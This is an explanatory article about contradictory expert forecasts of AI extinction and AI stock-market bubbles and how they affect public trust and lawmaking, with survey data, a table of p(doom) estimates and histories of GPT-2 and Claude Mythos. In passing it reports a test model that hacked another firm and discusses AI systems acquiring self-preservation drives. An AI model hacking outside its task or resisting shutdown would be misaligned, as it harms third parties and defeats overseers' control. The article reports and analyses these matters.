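# Contradictory Forecasts of AI Catastrophe and Public Trust in Expert Warnings

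## Kinds of contradiction and kinds of trust

Expert warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements that the technology could cause serious harm, made by people with relevant knowledge. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). The public has since heard many more such warnings, along with contradictory forecasts that the danger is close to nil or that AI is a financial bubble about to burst. The question is whether hearing both makes people and officials trust the warnings less, and whether that changes what becomes law.

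Within one week of September 2026, CBS News reported two forecasts about AI that seem to conflict. On the 9th, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Five days later, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that Capital Economics, an investment advisory firm, expected the AI bubble in the stock market to begin bursting in 2027 and the S&P 500 index of large American companies to fall by at least 20% that year. Together, the forecasts suggest that AI may soon be powerful enough to end humanity and may also soon disappoint its investors. A reader could believe both,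 believe only one, or dismiss both and trust the next expert less. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the coverage leaves people short of answers.

### Four kinds of contradiction

Forecasts can clash in at least four ways.

- Disagreement between sources: different experts give incompatible forecasts at the same time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, Field notes, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.
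- Revision: the same source changes its own forecast. Capital Economics once expected the AI bubble to burst in 2026, according to Arabian Business; by February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, the firm had moved the date to 2027.
- Expired forecast: the date passes without the event. Capital Economics had also expected the S&P 500 to peak in 2025 and then reverse sharply, yet in September 2026 CBS News was still describing a bubble that had carried stocks to record highs and was only starting to deflate.
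- Opposed catastrophes: experts predict two disasters with contrary causes, as in that September week.

A revised forecast is awkward for the individual forecaster, so it is misleading to lump it together with other contradictions as "the experts can't make up their minds". Financial Express' *Michael Burry moves up market correction timeline* (2026) reported that the investor had brought forward his date for the crash, which gave his followers a reason to reassess him. They might conclude that he follows the evidence, or that his first date was never worth much, but his change of mind is not evidence about anyone else's competence.

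A disagreement is different. A reader who hears 99% and zero knows that at least one expert is badly wrong and has no easy way to tell which, so the doubt can spread to the whole field, including experts who have never changed their numbers. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, draws the general conclusion in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026): predictions are all over the place because "we are clueless". That goes further than the disagreement alone warrants. Experts can differ about the odds and still agree about what deserves attention. In Field's survey of 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. (Only about a tenth of those Field emailed replied, so the percentages are rough.)

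Unlike the other kinds of contradiction, an expired forecast can be checked against what happened. How much it should lower trust depends on how confident the forecast was.

Forecasts of opposed catastrophes need not contradict each other. A crash requires profits to be later or lower than investors hoped, while extinction requires machines that people cannot control, so both could happen. Burry points out that companies kept raising their capital spending after technology stocks began to fall in the dot-com bust, and he thinks AI companies could do the same. The two warnings also tend to come from different professions, here a market economist and an alignment researcher, so an error by one is little reason to doubt the other. But someone who thinks of both as "AI experts" may treat them as one source that contradicts itself.

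### What a probability forecast claims

Hubinger's forecast is weaker than the headlines suggest. An event with a 10% chance probably will not happen, so humanity's survival to September 2036 would not refute him. The usual test for someone who forecasts in probabilities is calibration, which means checking whether about one in ten of the events they gave a 10% chance occurred. Nobody can run that test on human extinction, because it can happen at most once and would leave no one to check the result.

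The figure is therefore a degree of belief, not a measured rate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that 10% was a not unreasonable estimate, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. People in the field half-jokingly call such numbers p(doom), which Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, explains as each person's probability that the machines will doom the species. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. This is a good objection to a bare percentage, but it has less force against a dated forecast of some nearer event.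 Capital Economics' forecast for 2027 could prove plainly wrong, so the firm has risked its reputation in a way that someone who gives extinction a 10% chance has not.

Two probabilities conflict only if they concern the same event over the same period, and often they do not. Sometimes the periods differ. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's "more than 10%" covered the next ten years. The Irish Times column gave a chance of more than 10% by 2030, which seems to combine Coxon's date with Hubinger's number. (The columnist may not be solely responsible, since *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) credits Coxon himself with a figure of about 10%.) The change of period matters because, if the risk were the same every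 year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% over the first four, while 10% over four years would mean about 23% over ten. Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. His two statements are about different systems, so they do not conflict, and together they suggest that he expects most of the danger towards the end of the ten years.

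Forecasts can also seem to conflict because they cover disasters of different severity. The Irish Times also cites a group of nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. A second study, of 89 experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction), put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The first number is 80 times the second, but it covers an extra century and includes disasters that some people survive. A fairer comparison uses the second group's 2.1% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population, which includes everything the first group was forecasting. Extended to 2200 at a constant yearly risk, 2.1% becomes roughly 5%, still far below 30.5%. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from the wording of the questions, but a real disagreement of perhaps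 a factor of six remains.

Forecasts can also seem contradictory when a term has more than one meaning. John Higgins of Capital Economics forecast in February 2026 that the stock-market bubble would burst in 2027. In March, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *One AI bubble has already burst*, he concluded that an AI bubble had already burst. In September he saw the late stages of one. Dagens' *AI Stock Bubble May Have Burst* explains his March view. Share prices had fallen relative to company earnings, which deflates a bubble in valuations, but the earnings themselves might prove unsustainable, which would be a second and rarer kind of bubble. His view is coherent, but that is hard to see from headlines alone.

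Some alarming statements are scenarios rather than forecasts. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) modelled a slump that would follow an AI crash. The Bulgarian outlet Vesti.bg reported in *Кристалина Георгиева с прогноза за изкуствения интелект* that this was one of several scenarios, including one in which AI lifts the world economy, and that the IMF did not say which it thought most likely. UA.News' *The IMF has warned of the risk of an AI bubble* (2026) also stresses that the IMF does not call a collapse inevitable. If no crash comes, people may well remember the scenario as a failed prediction, even though the IMF did not predict a crash.

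### Belief, worry, trust and policy

If people notice a real contradiction, several things might change, and studies of "the effect on trust" often measure only one of them.

Belief in the danger is how likely or how serious a person thinks the harm is. Worry is how much the thought of it troubles them. The two don't always go together. About ten years ago, O'Connell spent months listening to people who feared superintelligent AI and was fascinated but not convinced, while others may believe there is a 10% chance of extinction without worrying much about it. Trust is the willingness to rely on a source, and it depends on whether the source seems competent and honest. Many researchers instead use the word credibility, which is how believable people judge a source or a particular message to be. Policy support is what the public says it wants government to do. Policy uptake is what officials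 and legislatures adopt in response to warnings.

Critics of the September warnings questioned both competence and honesty. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* questions competence, disputing the assumption that those who build the technology must know best how dangerous it is. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx questions the industry's honesty by tying its warnings to its profits. An answer to one complaint may not address the other. Coxon gave up his job, which is some evidence that he meant what he said, but he could still be mistaken. On competence, each camp can cite Field's survey against the other. The respondents least worried about catastrophe knew the fewest concepts from AI safety research, while the most worried were slightly less familiar with mainstream machine learning.

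Belief in the danger of AI can even rise while trust in AI companies falls. Coxon said that AI executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private. A hypothetical newspaper reader who believed him would think AI more dangerous than before, because insiders seem more frightened than they let on, and would also think the executives less honest. A poll would find her both alarmed about AI and doubtful that AI companies tell the truth. A fall in trust therefore doesn't prove that a warning has failed to persuade.

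Worry does not automatically lead to support for policy either. Véliz fears that panic about AI leaves some people paralysed and makes others willing to hand power to whoever promises safety, and these reactions would affect policy support differently. Policy action also doesn't have to depend on public trust. Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that a model under test had hacked another firm. Such an incident can prompt legislators to act even if they have no opinion about any expert's p(doom).

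### Survey experiments and effect sizes

Much of the evidence on these outcomes comes from survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts, then ask everyone the same questions. The groups should be alike on average, so researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the texts if those differences are larger than chance would produce. Field's survey included a small experiment of this kind. Each respondent read one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the baseline was an ordinary magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk on a five-point scale before and after reading. The ratings measured beliefs but not trust in the writers of the passages, so even a clear result would not have shown whether the passages affected that trust.

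To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers convert results into effect sizes. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and a d of 0.8 is large. Responses to Field's statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, so a small effect would move the average by about a quarter of a point and a large one by almost a full point. If answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of one group score above the other group's average when d is 0.2, and about 79% do when d is 0.8. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

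A large d does not by itself show a cause. Academics and safety researchers in Field's survey differed by 1.7 points on that statement, a d of about 1.4, but they were not randomly assigned to their careers. A small experiment can also miss a real effect. With 111 people divided among four passages, about 28 read each one, and a simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only a d of around 0.75 or more. Asking the same people before and after makes smaller effects somewhat easier to detect.

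Experiments therefore cover only part of the path from a contradictory forecast to a law, usually over minutes or weeks and with texts that researchers wrote or selected. The record of forecasts shows which contradictions the public could have encountered, and how many remain once dates and definitions match. Reasoning about reliability shows how much trust should fall after a missed forecast, which may be far from how much it does fall. Polls describe whole populations and track them over years, but they rarely isolate why opinion moved. Earlier alarms in other fields let historians follow trust for decades after a real warning, but those cases differ from AI. Studies of officials cover the people who draft and vote on rules, who may not react as the public does. The record of AI lawmaking is the only direct evidence of whether lawmakers take up expert warnings, and it is the hardest to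 interpret because lobbyists, incidents and elections also influence every bill.

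## What the public has been told about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war followed in May. The fear reached a larger audience in 2023, but it was not new. Prospect points to Stephen Hawking's warnings and to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

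Geoffrey Hinton left Google that same May so that he could speak freely about the dangers. His warning, one of the first to become famous, revised his own earlier forecast. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton told the New York Times he had once thought general AI (roughly, a system as capable as a person at most mental work) was decades away, and that he was now shortening his estimate.

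Within a week of the extinction statement, The Star published *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), in which Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, said the existential threat might be "overblown". This was consistent with his signing the pause letter in March, though a casual reader could have thought he had changed sides. He wanted companies to slow down because of harms he considered likelier than extinction, and he has held that position ever since. Because alarm and reassurance have circulated together from the start, nobody can compare public trust before and after the experts began to disagree.

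### Dates, jobs and bubbles

Forecasts grew more specific in 2025, which made them easier to get wrong. In March, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, that had not happened across the software industry.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, humanity is dead by about 2030. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians (the years by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening) were somewhat later. A forecaster who thinks 2027 is the most likely year may also allow for delays of a decade or more, which makes the median later. The authors have since revised their dates, first to later years and then,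 in 2026, to earlier ones. The forecast has not expired, because 2027 has not arrived, but the year in the title may lead readers to treat it as a deadline.

That same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Also that year, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, examined three ways AI might cause extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. They concluded that all three would require human action and that anyone attempting them would face severe obstacles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Their conclusions were far less dire than Yudkowsky and Soares's, but they also wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

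Warnings about jobs show the same pattern. Amodei has repeatedly warned of mass unemployment, but Anthropic's own researchers found "no systematic increase in unemployment for highly exposed workers since late 2022". Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI* reports that Marcus used this finding against Amodei. They could both be right, because Amodei's warning is about future unemployment. Marcus's better evidence is that the payments company Klarna gave up on automating its customer service 11 months after declaring the human workers obsolete, though one company's reversal is little help in predicting employment in 2035.

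Capital Economics also warned repeatedly of a crash, and in the autumn of 2026 the IMF set out a scenario of a slump. Newspaper readers could by now have heard that AI would kill them, take their jobs, or ruin their pensions by proving less capable than forecast.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In that sentence he described other people's beliefs and gave no probability. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the reply at length. Hubinger introduced his figure of more than 10% with "I personally think" and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that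 surpasses human intelligence. He was worried about AI that improves itself, not about present models.

Other Anthropic researchers backed them up. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years" and that concern generally rose with seniority, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

Coxon gave several interviews afterwards, and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* collects his statements. He told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027. The first statement is about what existing models can do, the second is about when people might lose control of future ones, and his original post is about when that loss might become fatal. Read together,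 they can look like three different forecasts of the same thing.

Reports attributed the estimate to different sources as it spread. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) correctly attributed the 10% to Hubinger in the body of the article, but the summary above it credited Anthropic. O'Connell wrote that Amodei had publicly agreed with a figure of about 10%, which O'Connell attributed to Coxon. Readers of these versions would think a company had calculated the odds, when one employee had offered a personal guess. At the end of September, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic itself had mentioned "existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for its stock-market flotation. But companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so this is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe than Hubinger's post is of what he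 believes.

*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) appeared two days after the resignation. Marcus defended Coxon against attacks on his character and accepted that he could testify to what staff at the two companies think, but denied that this made him an authority on extinction. Marcus argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted power, someone would still have to explain how it would get from wanting power to killing everyone, and he had never seen anyone do so convincingly. He also thinks that a decade of such warnings has made the AI companies richer, which is close to an accusation of crying wolf. The headline rejects a prediction that Coxon did not make, that AI *will* kill everyone by 2030. But Marcus also told readers that they need not worry about the scenario at all, which does contradict Hubinger. In a milder post, quoted in Talking Points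 Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he said he disagreed with Coxon about timing and found his account of the laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)".

Very little of this was new, but far more people saw it. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. The comparison is rough, because one person can account for several views and Fortune used generative AI in researching the article. Lichtenberg suggests that opposition to data centres had already soured the public on AI. He also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible because people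 keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right. Many people probably first saw a numerical estimate of the risk of human extinction in September 2026.

The argument was still going in November, by which time Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had been trading open letters with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker holds that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased without limit, and that any intelligent system will be good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that the trend need only continue. He also accuses Pinker of having doubted further progress at every generation of the GPT models since 2019. If this opponent's summary is fair, the sceptics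 have also made forecasts that proved wrong. By then, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) was distinguishing AI safety from AI doom.

### The expert estimates side by side

Headlines usually give the percentage but omit the event or the deadline. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's estimate beside those of Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei to show that he was not alone. The table adds the group forecasts, including two that The Irish Times cited, and a survey of machine-learning researchers that Field describes.

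| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 (Hindustan Times) | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton (Axios) | Human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Musk (Axios) | "The risk" | None given | Up to 20% |
| Amodei, 2025 (Axios) | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Nine forecasters, 2023 (The Irish Times) | AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
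| 89 superforecasters and other experts (The Irish Times) | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Machine-learning authors (Field) | "Catastrophic outcomes" | None given | About 40% of them said over 10% |

Several of these forecasts seem to contradict each other only because they describe different events. Amodei's 25% includes bad outcomes that people survive, so he could agree with Hubinger about extinction. Hinton's 10–20% could be compatible with almost any other forecast, because it has no deadline and reports differ on which event it refers to. Axios gives it as the chance of extinction, whereas Lichtenberg gives it as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe". Nobody in the top four rows clearly contradicts anybody else, though the insiders' figures may look scattered.

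The gap between Hubinger and the superforecasters, however, widens when the definitions are matched. His ten-year forecast period falls entirely within theirs, which runs to 2100. If the chance of extinction by 2036 is over 10%, the chance by 2100 must also be over 10%, which is more than 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Their estimate is older and they might give a higher one now, but it would have to be far higher to match his.

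Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive help show where the disagreement lies. In April and May 2026, a panel of AI experts answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, while superforecasters expected it by 2047. Under the same condition, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039.

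The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI depends on a condition with an 80% chance of holding, which the headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out. Taking that condition into account, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039 (80% of 25%) and 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians for a group don't combine exactly. Someone who accepted the panel's dates and also put the chance of extinction by 2036 above 10%, as Hubinger does, would have to think that AGI arriving that early would more likely than not kill everyone. Hubinger therefore expects dangerous AI much sooner than the median expert does, expects it to be deadlier, or both.

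The definition of AGI also matters. The panel had to imagine a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could be very dangerous without meeting that definition, for example if it were excellent at hacking but poor at legal work. A footnote in the same article gives a stricter definition, which requires outperforming *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Readers who relied on the footnote would misunderstand what the experts had forecast.

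The panel mostly revised its forecasts upward. Its members predicted twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts were modest, and about three-quarters of the 264 stayed within one level of their first answer. The panel may still have been too cautious about the near future. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR, an organisation that runs such tests, had already recorded just over three hours before the survey closed.

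Even so, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters on the panel expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. A person can hold that view and also think there is a 10% chance of disaster, just as a surgeon can recommend a risky operation. Axios, by contrast, compares the risk to flying. Inside a laboratory, 10% may be shorthand for great uncertainty, but nobody would board an aircraft whose maker quoted those odds.

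The typical economic forecast is more moderate than either set of headlines. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030, a small fall in the share of people in the labour force, in line with demographic change, and annual economic growth of 2.5%, half a percentage point above the usual official forecast. When asked about a scenario of rapid AI progress, experts forecast growth of around 4% and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs. Headlines reporting "little effect on jobs" and "10 million jobs lost" could both describe the study accurately, provided the second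 made clear that the figure assumes rapid progress.

### Why the experts disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree because they have different values or because one side does not know the facts. They analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, released between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break down each guest's remarks on AI risk into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and then to compare guests who had reached opposite conclusions. They looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the guests settled all the others.

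On extinction, two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned predictions or causal claims, although such claims made up only about 39% of the premises. Current facts made up another 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. Values accounted for 11%. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the present state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero because he expects AI to improve gradually enough for defences to keep up, much as spam filters did. Yampolskiy puts it at 99% because he thinks a single failure could be final. Both estimates depend on predictions, so no fact about today's models would settle their disagreement.

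Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This is good evidence that the extraction was reliable, but weaker evidence about the later step, in which the models decided what the guests disagreed about. The sample is also limited to guests whom one host chose to invite. Still, the paper cites a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months. That project also traced their differences mainly to forecasts and causal models, and it produced little agreement.

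Field found two clusters of belief among his 111 respondents. Some see AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not having read the arguments.

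The evidence that unfamiliarity with safety concepts leads people to dismiss the risk is thin. Knowledge of another such concept, instrumental convergence (the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself), had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking catastrophic risks overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Cause could also run the other way, since people who find the danger silly have little reason to study it. And most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that Field belonged to. Safety researchers and academics also differed on timing, with safety researchers tending to think that existing methods could produce AGI and academics tending to think they could not.

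His survey also found that respondents who worked in industry were, on average, slightly more inclined than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, which complicates Coxon's phrase "the people building AI". These respondents were few and did not necessarily work at the leading laboratories, so the finding doesn't refute Coxon or Marks, but it suggests that fear inside Anthropic may not be typical of the profession.

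Karger and colleagues found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Their disagreement about how soon it would arrive mattered less. If that is right, faster AI progress will not bring the forecasts together, because experts who saw the same AI arrive at the same time would still disagree about how many jobs it would destroy.

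### Do the same outlets alternate?

Some outlets publish both sides. Zeteo, a news site, ran an essay by Soares arguing that the threat is real, followed the next day by one from Marx arguing that it is not. Its editor announced the pair as a debate, so readers would see a disagreement between two people. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, presented the conflict less clearly. One of its articles treated the September warnings as a serious worry, though it doubted the companies' motives. Another, *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, argued that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it cannot decide anything.

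Fortune published Lichtenberg's article on the afternoon of 10 September. Forlini (2026), published less than three hours later, begins with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". Fortune has also published Marcus's argument against panic over jobs and reported Capital Economics' forecast of a crash.

The Irish Times provides the longest run of coverage. Its *Will AI kill us all?* (2026), published on 17 September, told readers that AI could sound terrifying but that its real dangers were not yet clear. Over the next five days the paper published O'Connell's sceptical column, an article asking whether a pension was still worth having, and Linehan's piece on how few answers the coverage provided. It also ran a report on how talk inside AI companies was "increasingly turning to doomsday". On 26 October, *AI apocalypse?* (2026) placed these fears in the long history of predictions that the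 world is about to end.

A newspaper does not contradict itself by reporting one person's forecast and another person's doubts. Within a week, CBS News reported predictions of both extinction and a crash, but it made neither prediction itself. Readers may not notice the difference between reporting a forecast and making one, and many will have seen only one of the articles.

The Los Angeles Times column complained that almost every news site and cable show had run the doom story. The linguist Emily Bender told Prospect's readers that the media ignore critics of the industry or put them in a "sceptics box". Neither gave a count. Checking their claims would require a content analysis, in which researchers sample articles by a fixed rule and classify each one as, say, alarming, promotional or sceptical. To measure how often outlets alternate between these kinds of coverage, they would also have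 to follow each outlet over time. Nobody appears to have published such a study for AI risk, so examples like those above show that outlets carry opposed forecasts, but not how often.

Koçak and colleagues' data come closest to showing what the public has been told, but they cover a single podcast. Guests reached 209 conclusions about extinction, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When the researchers paired optimists with pessimists, 82% of the pairs held incompatible conclusions about extinction, compared with 37% for jobs. A regular listener would therefore often have heard real contradictions about extinction, while many of the apparent disagreements about jobs were between claims that could both be true.

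## The charge of crying wolf, and what a missed forecast proves

Some critics of the September warnings think the AI industry has raised too many alarms to be believed again. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that technology executives have spent years warning of lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control. "None of that has come to pass," he writes. His essay appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a British campaign group. He still believes that rogue AI could attack critical infrastructure or build bioweapons, but he thinks constant exaggeration makes those dangers harder to take seriously. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, had already said in late 2024 that people were starting to discount such predictions because each new system came out and the world carried on.

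The accusation combines three claims: that past alarms were false, that estimates so far apart show that nobody knows anything, and that the warnings are a form of advertising. Carissa Véliz makes the second claim.

### The model that OpenAI held back

The usual example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Given an opening, it could continue for about a page in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. The company therefore withheld the full model and released a version that, MIT Technology Review reported, was 8% of the size.

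In the announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement did not forecast catastrophe, give a probability, or use the phrase "too dangerous to release". The Gradient's *OpenAI*, a plea for the company to publish the model, attributed that phrase to press coverage. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* presented it as OpenAI's own.

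People disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on the decision, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing up the hints. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. Over those nine months its partners learned that misuse was possible. Readers in a Cornell survey rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave a version half the size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*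 (2019), the company's own study, concluded that unskilled users were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought.

The harm OpenAI feared had not arrived by the time it released the model, but it is hard to know whether the delay helped prevent it. According to OpenAI, more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, which suggests that a determined propagandist could have done the same. But some other developers were also careful. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model and did not release its largest versions.

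The alarm over GPT-2 looks more premature than baseless. Critics of extinction talk now count fake and abusive content among AI's real dangers. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, lists fraud and deepfakes that undermine democracy, and Prospect adds disinformation. Models far more capable than GPT-2 produce that material, so OpenAI was roughly right about the kind of harm but wrong about which model to worry about.

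Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar lesson. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he writes that people can correctly foresee a risk but misjudge its timing, scale and severity, which is a serious problem if they use the forecast to justify policy now. Miles Brundage, another former policy lead at OpenAI, is less apologetic. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his complaint that OpenAI now misdescribes the release. Brundage argues that publishing the model at once would probably have been fine, but that nobody could have been confident of this in February 2019.

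In April 2026 Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It first gave access only to selected organisations, then put a version with added safeguards on general sale about two months later. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus calls this the same routine as in 2019: "Scare, hype, release." He points out that Clark and two other Anthropic founders co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

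But the later release does not show that the alarm was false. Anthropic had already said in April that it planned to sell such models once it had developed safeguards, The Decoder reported. It also offered more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had written 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser in a test where an earlier model wrote two. These figures are mostly Anthropic's own. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, cybersecurity experts agreed that the model's abilities mattered, though not all accepted the most alarming claims.

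### Which forecasts have failed

Many of the failed predictions that critics cite were promises rather than false alarms. Jones mentions Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would be gone within two years, Elon Musk's that people would walk on Mars within ten years, and Mark Zuckerberg's that we would soon live and work in the metaverse. Prospect cites the researchers of the 1950s who expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. These failures are good reasons to doubt the industry's timing, and the same impatience could make its warnings premature.

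Defenders of the warnings say that very few forecasts of catastrophe have failed. The extinction statement of May 2023 gave no date, and neither did the pause letter before it. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people was 5 to 20 years away, so the period he gave does not end until 2043. Around the end of 2024, one supporter of AI safety work asked Twitter users for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none that qualified. This is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the supporter judged the answers.

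The replies did include some embarrassing proposals. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, wanted strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10^23 arithmetic operations, including outside audits and possible withdrawal from use. Companies had already released models above that level, and no disaster followed.

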